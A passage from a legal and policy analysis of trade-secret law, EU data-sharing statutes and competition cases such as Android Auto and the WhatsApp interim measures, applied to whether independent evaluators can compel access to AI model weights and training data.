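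National parliaments cannot remove the European exceptions. The Directive sets a minimum level of protection, and LESI's *The Trade Secrets Directive* (2024) explains that member states may protect holders more strongly only if they respect the safeguards for third parties.

None of this obliges a developer to give anyone access. The exceptions are defences for someone who has already obtained or disclosed a secret, and Article 3(2) makes access lawful only where another rule provides for it. These provisions do little for the evaluator in the invented case, which has only an API. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes in its summary of the Directive that observing and testing a publicly available product is a lawful way to discover secrets, so the evaluator can study the model's outputs. But the developer's terms of use may prohibit reverse engineering.

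### The European test for compelled access

A European developer challenging an access law would invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Under Article 52, a legislature may limit either right if it does so by law, respects the essence of the right, and pursues an aim of general interest or protects the rights of others. The limit must also be proportionate, so a court asks whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

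In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the European Court of Justice applied this test to compelled access. Sky held the exclusive right to broadcast Europa League football matches in Austria. EU law required it to let other broadcasters take short extracts for the news and to charge no more than the cost of providing access, which was zero. Sky wanted to recover part of what it had paid for the rights.

The court upheld the rule. It accepted that the rule limited Sky's freedom to conduct its business, but found that letting Sky charge more could deter some broadcasters and leave the public less informed. The rule also covered only extracts of up to 90 seconds, shown in general news programmes. Sky's property argument failed because Sky signed its contract after the EU adopted the access rule. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about the data Monsanto submitted after 1978.

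For the hypothetical evaluator, the outcome would depend mostly on whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well. Its planned tests need only controlled access, so a law requiring the developer to hand over a copy of the weights would be difficult to defend. A law requiring controlled access would have a good chance of being upheld if the legislature could show that an ordinary API was not enough. An order to publish the weights would also raise the question of whether any of the developer's right remained.

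#### Who must prove the harm

The developer cannot keep every document secret just by marking it "confidential". The European Court of Justice made this clear on 22 January 2020 in two cases brought against the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines before they go on sale in the EU. *PTC Therapeutics* concerned a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. *MSD Animal Health* concerned toxicology reports on Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. Outsiders had asked for the reports under the EU's rules on public access to documents, and the EMA decided to release them after removing some details.

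Those rules allow an agency to withhold a document if releasing it would undermine commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The companies argued that the agency should presume the entire reports confidential because competitors could use them to win approval for their own products. Advocate General Gerard Hogan largely agreed. The court disagreed, holding that an agency may presume some kinds of document confidential but does not have to.

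If the agency examines the document itself, the company has to explain in time how releasing particular material would specifically and actually harm it. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. A general warning that competitors might misuse a report does not meet this standard, and both companies lost.

The rulings give auditors limited help. They concern documents that an agency already holds, so they would not help an AI regulator equivalent to the EMA obtain a developer's files. But they deal with disclosure to anyone who asks, which is riskier for a company than confidential access by one auditor. If a company must identify the sensitive passages and explain the danger to stop an agency from disclosing a report, there is little reason to accept a vaguer objection to letting an auditor read it.

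#### Who weighs the secret against the request

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice considered a secret that neither the public nor an agency had seen. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information but claimed the rest was a trade secret.

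The court held that the company had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how it had reached the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed that this information included trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much she could see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the court held that a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance in this way.

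This procedure would suit AI audits well because it prevents the developer from judging its own claim of secrecy. However, it depends on an existing right of access. The woman had one because the company had used her personal data to make a decision about her, while the invented evaluator has no comparable right to a model's internals. The two also want different things. She could understand the decision without seeing the algorithm, but the evaluator needs to examine the machinery itself. (The EU's Data Act, Digital Services Act and AI Act each contain their own trade-secret clauses.)

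### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 extended the American dispute over trade secrets to AI developers. Since 1 January 2026, companies that offer generative AI systems to Californians have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports. The law gives auditors no access beyond this public summary.

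xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. Its complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that California was taking its property, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement against it while the case continued.

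Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and he wrote that its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that it had met this heavy burden, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The European court raised a similar objection in the EMA cases. Although the two courts applied different rules, both expected a company claiming secrecy to connect a particular disclosure with a particular loss.

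xAI's case is also harder because California's law asks only for a summary. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that it is easier to claim trade secrecy for a specific recipe or set of manufacturing instructions than for general information, which gives less away to competitors. This reasoning would be less helpful to an auditor who asked for the full training data or the weights, where the developer's claim to secrecy is strongest.

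Bernal denied xAI an injunction without ruling that the law is constitutional, as Loring (2026) emphasises. The judge wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but that was not enough for an injunction.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. Bernal's order is therefore the latest ruling in the case.

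The Ninth Circuit's climate decision of 9 November concerned free speech, not secrecy. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The court blocked a requirement to report emissions from independent businesses such as suppliers, because that information was too far removed from the company's own operations. A summary of training data looks more like the first kind of report, since it describes how the developer made its own product. An order to give an auditor confidential access to a model would be even less like forcing a company to make public statements, although a duty to write reports for the auditor might revive the free speech objection.

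### The public, a competitor and an auditor bound to secrecy

The harm from compelled disclosure depends largely on who receives the secret. In *Monsanto*, the US Supreme Court wrote that a holder loses its property right by disclosing a secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". Publication permanently ends the property right, which is why the tobacco companies fought Massachusetts's disclosure law but accepted Texas's. Disclosure to a competitor can do serious damage even if the competitor promises secrecy, because its engineers may use what they learn without telling anyone. Disclosure to an auditor who is bound to secrecy and sells no rival product leaves the secret legally intact.

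An evaluation company that works for several developers is somewhere in between, because it may carry know-how from one to another. Courts have dealt with similar problems for decades in lawsuits between competitors, where each side needs to see the other's confidential files. They mainly use confidentiality rings, neutral experts and secure rooms.

A confidentiality ring is a named group of people who may see secret material under binding limits on its use and disclosure. Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive lets a court hearing a trade-secret case restrict documents and hearings to such a group. To keep the trial fair, the group must include at least one individual from each party and that party's lawyers. American judges are often stricter and admit only outside lawyers and experts. For an AI audit, the ring might consist of three evaluators who agree not to work for another developer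 for a year.

Members of the confidentiality ring cannot unlearn what they have seen. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), a US appeals court held that judges may temporarily bar lawyers who see an opponent's technical secrets in a lawsuit from writing related patent applications for their own client. Even an honest lawyer, the court reasoned, may be unable to avoid drawing on those secrets. An evaluator who has studied how one laboratory trains its models has the same problem. If a member leaks something, the developer first has to trace the leak, and damages will not make the information secret again. The ring also limits the audit, because members cannot ask colleagues outside it to check their work.

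A court or authority can limit who learns the secret by appointing a neutral expert. The expert examines the material and gives the parties only a conclusion, such as whether the model's internal state conflicted with its answers. The European Court of Justice approved a similar arrangement for public contract disputes in *Varec* (2008), where a losing bidder had challenged the award of a Belgian army contract for tank parts. The court held that the review body must be able to see the whole file but may keep the winner's business secrets from the loser.

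This arrangement protects the developer from the party making the request, but not from the expert. It also prevents that party from testing the expert's reasoning, which is a serious weakness in AI safety, where specialists disagree about how to interpret a model's activations. An evaluator could use a new method only if the expert agreed to run it, and an expert who answers only the court's questions may miss a problem nobody expected.

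A secure room keeps the material under the holder's control. In a copyright case that Sarah Silverman and other authors brought against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 on rules for inspecting the company's training data. The plaintiffs' representatives would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. They could not bring phones or cameras or copy any data, but they could take notes under restrictions. An evaluator could test model weights in much the same way.

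Even there, visitors can remember what they see, and the room does not protect the privacy of users whose conversations appear in the data unless someone removes their details first. The auditor's own work is also exposed, because the holder runs the equipment and may be able to see the auditor's searches. In a separate copyright case, The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that the company provided. They told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased their search data from one machine, and that the recovered files had lost their names and folder structure. The newspapers did not allege that this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested and denied that any files were lost.

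After an audit, the developer may object to what the auditor wants to publish. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI ask for redactions, and a statute could add the standard from the EMA cases. The developer would have to identify each passage it wanted removed and explain the specific harm from publishing it, and an authority would settle any disagreement. This would protect a training method mentioned in a report without hiding a finding that the model had deceived its testers.

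## 2006 to 2026: sector laws that compel data sharing and the EU's general rule

Trade-secret law allows legislatures to order disclosure, and the EU has done so in several industries. It requires chemical companies to share data from animal tests with competitors, carmakers to give independent garages repair information, and banks to let other firms read customers' account data. Someone requesting data under these laws does not have to prove dominance, indispensability or the other conditions of a refusal-to-supply case, because the legislature has already decided who may receive which data.

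In 2020 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a general rule on when rights to data access are justified. The Data Act of 2023 went beyond that rule by giving users of connected products a right to data in every industry.

### Chemicals, cars and bank accounts

The three laws address different failures, and they also differ on payment and secrecy.

| | Animal tests (REACH, 2006) | Vehicle repair information (2007 and 2018) | Bank accounts (second Payment Services Directive, 2015) |
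|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Companies repeat tests on animals that someone has already done | Carmakers can shut independent garages out of the repair market | Banks can keep new payment and budgeting services away from customers' accounts |
| Who receives the data | Companies registering the same substance | Garages, toolmakers, technical publishers, inspection services and other independent operators | Authorised or registered firms, with the customer's consent |
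| Who pays | The recipient pays a share of the cost of the test | The recipient pays a reasonable and proportionate fee | The bank bears the cost |
| How secrets are kept | The recipient may get permission to cite a study without seeing the full report | Accredited bodies vet garages that want anti-theft data | The recipient may use the data only for the service the customer requested |

REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, makes companies register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency before they produce or import a tonne or more of it a year. A registration must describe the substance's hazards, which can require tests on animals. If another company has registered the substance within the past 12 years, the newcomer must ask that company for any studies on vertebrates and may not repeat them.

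The two companies must make every effort to agree on a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way to share the cost. If they fail, the newcomer tells the agency, which lets the newcomer cite the studies once it has paid a share. The earlier registrant therefore cannot block the newcomer by refusing to negotiate, but it can sue for a proportionate share of what it spent, or for an equal share if it handed over the full report. After 12 years, other companies can use the submitted study summaries without paying.

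Competition law could not have produced this result. The holder of a study need not be dominant, and the study is not indispensable because a newcomer can repeat the test. REACH is meant to prevent such repeat tests. A company that repeats a test pays the laboratory but bears none of the harm to the animals, so it might prefer doing that to dealing with a rival.

Repair information is closer to an ordinary competition problem. In September 2007 the Commission used competition law to secure binding commitments from DaimlerChrysler, Fiat, General Motors and Toyota to share technical information with independent garages. Regulation 715/2007, adopted the same year, covered every carmaker, and Regulation 2018/858 later replaced its rules on repair information. Carmakers must give independent operators the same access they give their authorised dealers.

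Two judgments from 2023 show that data holders have little room to object under this kind of statute. In one of them, *A.T.U. and Carglass v FCA Italy*, the European Court of Justice held that a carmaker cannot impose conditions on access that the 2018 regulation does not contain. FCA Italy, which makes Fiat cars, had given garages full use of a car's diagnostic system only if they registered with the company and connected their tools over the internet to a server it had chosen. FCA argued that these conditions protected against hacking.

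In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania*, an association of parts dealers wanted the lorry maker Scania to provide vehicle identification numbers, which dealers use to find the right part. These numbers are personal data if the recipient can reasonably link them to an owner. The court held that the 2018 regulation obliges manufacturers to supply the numbers, and that this obligation provides the legal basis required by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company therefore cannot cite privacy in general terms to refuse to provide data that a statute specifies.

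The 2018 regulation also helps people who want to test vehicles rather than repair them. The EU adopted it after Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Manufacturers must make available the data that third parties need to check vehicles for non-compliance, including the settings needed to replicate the official test conditions. The third parties must show a legitimate interest in public safety or environmental protection and have access to suitable testing facilities. They therefore don't have to compete with the manufacturer to qualify, whereas the need to be a competitor is the main obstacle for an AI evaluator under competition law.

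Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), access to bank accounts depends on the customer's consent. A customer can ask a budgeting app to collect transactions from several banks, or ask a payment firm to send money directly from an account. The bank must cooperate even if it has no contract with the app provider or payment firm. It may refuse access for objectively justified and documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, but it must report the refusal to the financial regulator.

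Banks and apps also needed secure connections, a way to identify each other and rules on who compensates a customer when a payment goes wrong. In *From (Horizontal and Sectoral) Data Access Solutions towards Data Governance Systems*, Kerber (2020) uses PSD2 and connected cars to argue that a right of access is often not enough, and that a successful scheme might need a package of additional rules on matters such as technical standards, safety and security. The FCA dispute supports this view, because it arose from a security measure that the manufacturer had designed for itself.

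### The Commission's rule of 2020

In February 2020, the Commission published *A European strategy for data* (COM(2020) 66), which found that companies were not sharing enough data with each other. They feared losing their competitive edge, did not trust recipients to keep to the contract, had unequal bargaining power and were unsure what the law allowed.

Even so, the strategy makes voluntary sharing the general principle. Access should become compulsory "only where specific circumstances so dictate", and where appropriate on fair, transparent, reasonable, proportionate or non-discriminatory terms. A footnote sets the conditions for a right of access:

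- it should be specific to a sector;
- someone has identified a market failure in that sector, or can foresee one;
- competition law cannot solve that failure;
- its scope takes account of the data holder's legitimate interests;
- it respects the existing legal framework.

Another footnote cites the rules on vehicle repair information and animal tests as variations of the principle. These examples help to interpret the conditions. "Market failure" must mean more than a lack of competition, because REACH deals mainly with needless animal testing. The competition-law condition more plausibly means that competition law cannot solve the problem across the whole sector than that it is completely powerless, since the Commission had already used it against four carmakers.

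The words "can be foreseen" allow a legislature to act before the harm occurs, but the footnote does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who must provide it. Whether safety audits of frontier models meet the conditions depends partly on the answers to those two questions.

The rule is not legally binding. The strategy is a communication, a Commission policy statement, whereas the EU treaties give binding force to regulations, directives and decisions. EU courts sometimes hold the Commission to guidelines on how it will use its own powers, such as its power to set fines. But a statement about future legislation cannot bind the European Parliament or the national governments, which together adopt most EU laws. So no court would annul an access law merely because it covered more than one sector.

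The rule still matters politically because a data holder can cite it against a proposal, and the Commission would have to explain why it had changed its position. Some of the conditions also overlap with binding law. For example, effective competition enforcement might count as a less restrictive measure under the EU Charter's proportionality test.

### When a market fails to share data

The economic case for compelled sharing is that data can be worth more to society than to its holder, and sharing does not use it up. *Using data as a production factor* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, identifies two benefits that a single holder may fail to realise. Other firms can reuse the data for new purposes, as when a garage uses data that a car collected while driving. Combining data from many sources can also reveal patterns that no single source shows.

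Some of these benefits go to people who are not part of the deal, which can prevent a worthwhile exchange. Suppose that sharing fault codes would save drivers €11 million a year and raise independent garages' profits by €4 million, but cost the carmaker €6 million in lost repair profits. Society would gain €9 million, but the carmaker would refuse because the garages could offer no more than the €4 million they stand to gain. Thousands of drivers would have to organise a collection to make up the difference.

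If the garages' own gain were €7 million, they could buy the codes and no law would be necessary. Market failure therefore requires more than a refusal to share. The total benefit must exceed the total cost, and something must prevent the parties from reaching a deal.

According to Bruegel, that obstacle is often the difficulty of making a deal. Partners are hard to find, and it is hard to tell how much the data adds to a service. The holder may also fear that the recipient will use the data against it. Pooling data from many companies is harder still, because someone has to set common formats and conditions.

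How much compelled sharing discourages investment in data depends on how the data is produced. Bruegel points out that collecting data often costs almost nothing extra when it is a by-product of another activity, as with the records a bank needs anyway, so letting others reuse the data does little to discourage collection. A toxicity study, however, can be expensive, and a company might wait for a competitor to pay for it if sharing were free. REACH reduces the incentive to wait by making the newcomer pay a share of the cost.

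### Sector rights, general rights or a competition test

The Commission prefers sector-specific rights, which have practical advantages. Car repair and banking use different data, and mistakes in each harm different people. A sector law can specify the data and the recipients in advance, and it can rely on a regulator that already knows the industry.

Bruegel doubts that the differences justify so many separate regimes. It argues that failures in data markets are very similar across industries and that EU data laws have become fragmented, costly to follow and possibly inconsistent. Its recommended model for other industries is the European Health Data Space, a law that pools health records for research and policy. Researchers pay only the marginal cost of access and processing, and the body that pools the data makes no profit from it. Bruegel would still adapt formats and technical requirements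 to each sector.

Kerber reports a broad consensus that general rules are preferable in theory, because separate regimes for different sectors create costs and distortions. But he says general criteria have proved difficult to identify and apply. The benefits for innovation have to be weighed against factors such as the incentive to produce data, business secrets, privacy and the requester's role in generating the data, and the result can differ greatly between types of data.

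Björn Lundqvist objects that the new sector laws open data to "any comers" without any examination of the competitive effects, whereas competition law sets a difficult test for anyone who requests data. He concludes that legislating this way "may prove disastrous" and that the Commission should reconsider granting access to everyone.

His concern is strongest where the recipient is a powerful competitor. A law that opened every carmaker's data to a company such as Google might strengthen Google more than it helped small garages. But "any comers" is too broad for PSD2 and REACH, since PSD2 admits only authorised or registered firms and REACH only companies registering the same substance. A competition test would also miss the purpose of a law such as REACH, which would be worth having even if it did not affect competition between chemical companies.

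A legislature can take account of Lundqvist's concern by restricting who receives data and what they may do with it, without making each requester prove an abuse of dominance. It can also combine general rules on secrecy and disputes with separate technical rules for each industry. The Data Act follows part of this approach.

### The Data Act

The Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. Its main right gives users of connected products, such as cars, tractors and smart watches, access to the data generated by using them. The company holding the data must provide whatever is readily available, free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously.

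A user can also tell the company to send the data to someone else, such as an independent repairer. The company may require the recipient to pay reasonable compensation, but small businesses and non-profit research organisations generally pay no more than the cost of providing the data.

The Act applies across industries, despite the Commission's own rule that access rights should be specific to a sector, but it contains some of the limits Lundqvist wants. Neither the user nor the recipient may use the data to develop a competing connected product, and the largest platforms, which the Digital Markets Act calls gatekeepers, cannot receive data through this route.

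#### Trade secrets

A trade secret does not automatically defeat a user's request. The holder must identify the secret and agree with the user on measures to protect it, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access rules. If they cannot agree, or the user fails to apply the measures, the holder may withhold the data or suspend sharing. It must then give written reasons and notify the national authority.

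Refusing altogether is harder. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* explains that the holder must show exceptional circumstances in which disclosing the particular data requested is highly likely to cause serious economic damage, even with protective measures in place. It must support this with objective evidence, such as how confidential the data is, how new and unusual the product is, and whether the holder could enforce its rights in the recipient's country. The user can challenge the refusal before the authority, a dispute settlement body or a court. In Germany, the authority has been the Federal Network Agency since 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

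An AI law could use the same sequence for a developer that objects to an audit. The threshold would need some adjustment, because "serious economic damage" does not cover the danger that stolen weights pose to outsiders. The Data Act has a separate rule for safety, under which a company and a user can agree to restrict access that would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people.

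#### Access for public bodies

Chapter V of the Act lets public authorities demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". It covers private-sector data in general, not only data from connected products. In a public emergency, an authority may request data that it needs and cannot obtain quickly and effectively by other means on equivalent conditions. Emergencies include human-caused disasters such as major cybersecurity incidents, but only if the emergency is officially determined or declared under the relevant law.

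Outside an emergency, an authority can request only non-personal data. It must have a specific public-interest task laid down in law, such as producing official statistics, and show that it cannot carry out that task without the data. It must also have exhausted other ways to get the data, including buying it, relying on existing legal duties to share it, and seeking new legislation that would make it available in time. Small companies are exempt from these non-emergency requests.

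All companies except small ones must supply data free of charge in an emergency. For other requests, they can generally charge their costs and a reasonable margin. The authority may demand trade secrets only to the extent strictly necessary and must protect them.

Article 21 lets the authority share data with outsiders for scientific research or analysis compatible with the original purpose. Recipients must work on a non-profit basis or have a public-interest mission recognised by law. They must not be under the significant influence of a company that could gain preferential access to the results, and they must protect the data as the authority would. The authority notifies the company that supplied the data before sharing it, and that company can complain to the national regulator. Recipients have no right to start the process or to see data that the authority has not requested.

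### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. The EU adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Data Act, however, remains unchanged. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the data part on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but Parliament still has to adopt its own. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), published on 10 November, describes the changes as "not yet law".

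The Commission wants to let holders also refuse to share trade secrets if they show a high risk that the secrets would unlawfully reach entities subject to weaker protection outside the EU. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the governments' position, kept this proposal. The ground also covers countries whose laws are strong but poorly enforced.

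Governments disagreed about how much further to go. Greenberg Traurig describes a draft that removes the words "exceptional circumstances" and lowers the threshold for serious damage from "highly likely" to "likely". In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that the text discussed in June would make the exemptions widely applicable and undermine the Act's main principles. The business federations' *Joint Business Statement* (2026), by contrast, called the Council's text of 18 June unacceptable because it had moved too far from the Commission's aim of simplification.

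In Parliament, the Legal Affairs Committee's draft opinion would delete the new ground. It says companies should first address risks through proportionate technical, organisational and contractual safeguards, and refuse only as a last resort (European Parliament, 2026). According to Simmons & Simmons, the Internal Market Committee's draft would also stop a holder from relying on "generalised assumptions" about a country or type of recipient, and would require authorities to review refusals quickly. But the joint draft from the two committees leading the negotiations did not address trade secrets, which Simmons & Simmons take as a sign that those committees accept the Commission's wording.

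The Council's October position would allow disclosure only after the holder and the user had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures, according to Society for Computers & Law. The existing Act contains a similar condition. The negotiations have yet to settle how easily a company can refuse once those measures are in place, which matters more to anyone requesting data.

The Commission also proposed limiting Chapter V to public emergencies, after companies complained that "exceptional need" was too broad. If the EU adopts that change, authorities will lose their general power to demand data outside emergencies. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the simplification packages by the end of 2026, but Lewis Silkin now puts the target at the end of 2027.

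### Why model weights and test results mostly fall outside the Act

The Data Act defines data broadly enough that model weights might qualify, since they are digital information. The user's right to data is much narrower. Bruegel describes the right as covering data generated by using tangible devices that can communicate, and recommends extending the Act to data from services. A chatbot used through a website is not a connected product. The servers behind it are not normally connected products either, because the Act excludes equipment whose main function is to store or process data for anyone other than its user.

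Even when a model runs inside a connected product, its weights come from the developer's training, not from the customer's use. The developer's staff produce the safety-test results, usually before the product goes on sale. The Act's recitals also exclude information that a company derives from product data through further investment, especially by using complex proprietary algorithms.

The non-profit evaluator in the invented case could buy a robot or car controlled by an AI model, which would make it a user with the right to request available sensor readings and records of what the machine did. This data might help it investigate dangerous behaviour, but it would not receive the model's activations or the right to fine-tune the model. When a voice assistant controls a connected product, the user can similarly request data from the interaction between the two, but not the model behind the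 assistant.

The Act's rules on switching between cloud services offer the evaluator little more. They let customers export the data that their own use of a service generates, but exclude the provider's trade secrets. If these rules applied to the developer's API, the evaluator could retrieve its own prompts and the model's answers, which it already has.

Chapter V is the main exception, because it is not limited to connected products. After a declared emergency involving an AI-assisted cyberattack, an authority could ask a developer for relevant logs or test results and share them with the evaluator under Article 21. Weights would be harder to obtain, because the authority would have to show that less sensitive material was not enough. Routine testing before release would not qualify as an emergency. The non-emergency route is also unlikely to help with model inspections, because an authority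 must first use its existing legal powers, and the AI Act already lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose models.

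## 2021 to 2026: competition law and access to digital platforms and AI models

While the EU was writing data-sharing duties into its sector laws, its courts were narrowing the cases in which a dominant firm can rely on *Bronner*. The most important change was to the requirement that the input be indispensable.

*Slovak Telekom* (2021) concerned the lines that connect Slovak homes to the telephone network. The national regulator had ordered Slovak Telekom, which owned the lines, to let competitors use them, and the European Commission fined the company for offering unfair terms. Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission should have proved the lines indispensable. The European Court of Justice disagreed because that requirement, from *Bronner*, protects a firm's freedom to decide whether to deal at all, and the regulator's order had already removed that freedom.

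Clifford Chance (2025) describes two other limits on *Bronner*. The *Bronner* condition did not apply in *Lithuanian Railways*, where the dominant company had destroyed the stretch of track at issue, or in *Google Shopping*, where the dispute was about how Google treated competing services in its search results, not whether it admitted them. None of the three cases involved a simple refusal to give a newcomer access.

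### Android Auto

Google's Android Auto shows certain phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. The Italian energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with its app, later called JuicePass, which helps drivers find, reserve and pay for charging points. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, an article on the case, recounts their exchange. Google answered that only media and messaging apps qualified. Enel pointed out that Google's own Maps and Waze were neither. Google then added navigation to the list, but said it could not admit other apps for safety and technical reasons. It offered to show Enel's charging points in Google Maps instead, or to let Enel build separate apps for individual carmakers.

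In 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Google €102 million and ordered it to open Android Auto to charging apps (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The authority treated the charging app JuicePass and Google Maps as competitors because both direct drivers to charging stations and compete for users' data. Google mainly argued that Android Auto could not be indispensable because drivers had increasingly used JuicePass without it (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025). Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, referred the question to the European Court of Justice.

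On 25 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the indispensability condition does not apply if a firm developed its platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it" (C-233/23), which made Google's argument irrelevant. The condition matters when a firm has built something only for its own business, because a duty to share would then force it into contracts it never planned and might discourage investment. A firm that built its platform for others has already spent money on serving them, so one more app does not fundamentally change its business model.

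An authority still has to show that the refusal could exclude, obstruct or delay a product that at least potentially competes with the dominant firm's own, but need not prove that it has done so. The growth of JuicePass did not prove the refusal harmless, because the app might have grown faster on Android Auto. The authority also does not have to define the downstream market with the usual precision, and a hypothetical market is enough.

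#### When an open platform can still refuse

A platform owner can refuse an app that would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or when access is impossible for another technical reason. Google had no template (a standard design for running one category of app on the dashboard) for car-charging apps, but the court held that a missing template does not by itself justify a refusal. The owner may take a reasonable time to build one if the work is difficult or it lacks the staff to do it quickly, and it may charge a fair and proportionate fee. The owner must give its justification for refusing, and the authority must then show why that justification fails.

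When the case returned to Rome, the Consiglio di Stato rejected Google's justifications. Google argued that Android was open but Android Auto was a closed product. The court replied that Google had already admitted other companies' apps to Android Auto. It also found Google's security argument unconvincing, partly because an internal document suggested that Google had excluded JuicePass as a matter of policy.

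*A Landmark Judgment* criticizes the new rule. Enel had never had access, so an order to admit it interferes with Google's property more than the orders in the earlier cases did. The purpose of a platform can also change. The first iPhone, in 2007, did not accept third-party apps, and today almost everyone who builds a platform relies on third parties, so the exception could cover every digital platform. The article therefore argues that courts should confine the ruling to digital platforms, though it acknowledges that the court's wording is broader. It cites *Magill* to show the risk of applying the ruling more widely. The broadcasters had licensed their listings to newspapers free of charge, and if that had made the listings "open", the strict conditions might never have applied.

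### The Commission's guidelines

On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusionary abuses and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The new guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission can depart from them if it gives reasons.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) keep the strict test for what they call a refusal to supply, in which a dominant firm denies a request for an input that it owns and developed solely for its own use. The input must be indispensable, and the refusal must be capable of eliminating all effective competition from the firm that asked. If intellectual property is involved, the refusal must generally also prevent a new product that consumers may want.

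The Commission calls other ways of limiting access "access restrictions". They can be abusive even if the input is not indispensable, provided that they depart from normal competition and could exclude competitors. Its examples include a dominant firm that:

- stops supplying existing customers who compete with it downstream and whose orders are ordinary;
- builds an input for third parties and then withholds it from some of them;
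- breaks a law, regulation or contract that limits its freedom to decide who gets access;
- imposes unfair or unreasonable conditions that degrade, delay or hinder access.

The guidelines help the evaluator under the strict test in one respect. *Bronner* and *IMS Health* differed on whether a refusal must exclude everyone or only the requester. The Commission requires only that it exclude the requester, so a developer could no longer defend a refusal just by naming the evaluators it has already admitted. But the Commission also repeats that access is normally not indispensable if a substitute exists, even a less advantageous one, so the developer could still point to its API.

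The third example could matter if a statute gave auditors a right of access. A dominant developer that ignored the statute would also risk a competition case, although the authority would still have to show harm to competition.

### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The Commission applied the distinction between open and closed platforms to AI before it adopted the guidelines. Companies can connect software to WhatsApp through a business API, and until January 2026 providers of AI assistants used it to offer chatbots inside the app. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, announced in October 2025 that it would exclude general-purpose assistants other than Meta AI. After the Commission objected, Meta readmitted them in March 2026 for a fee.

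On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. Its announcement, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), describes the ban as, at first sight, a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and the fee as equivalent to the ban. This wording closely follows *Android Auto*. Mondaq's legal commentary *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* adds that abuse is easier to prove when a firm withdraws access than when it refuses for the first time.

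The order lets ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke reach WhatsApp's users. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, stressed in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta only has to return to its earlier practice and does not have to build anything. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

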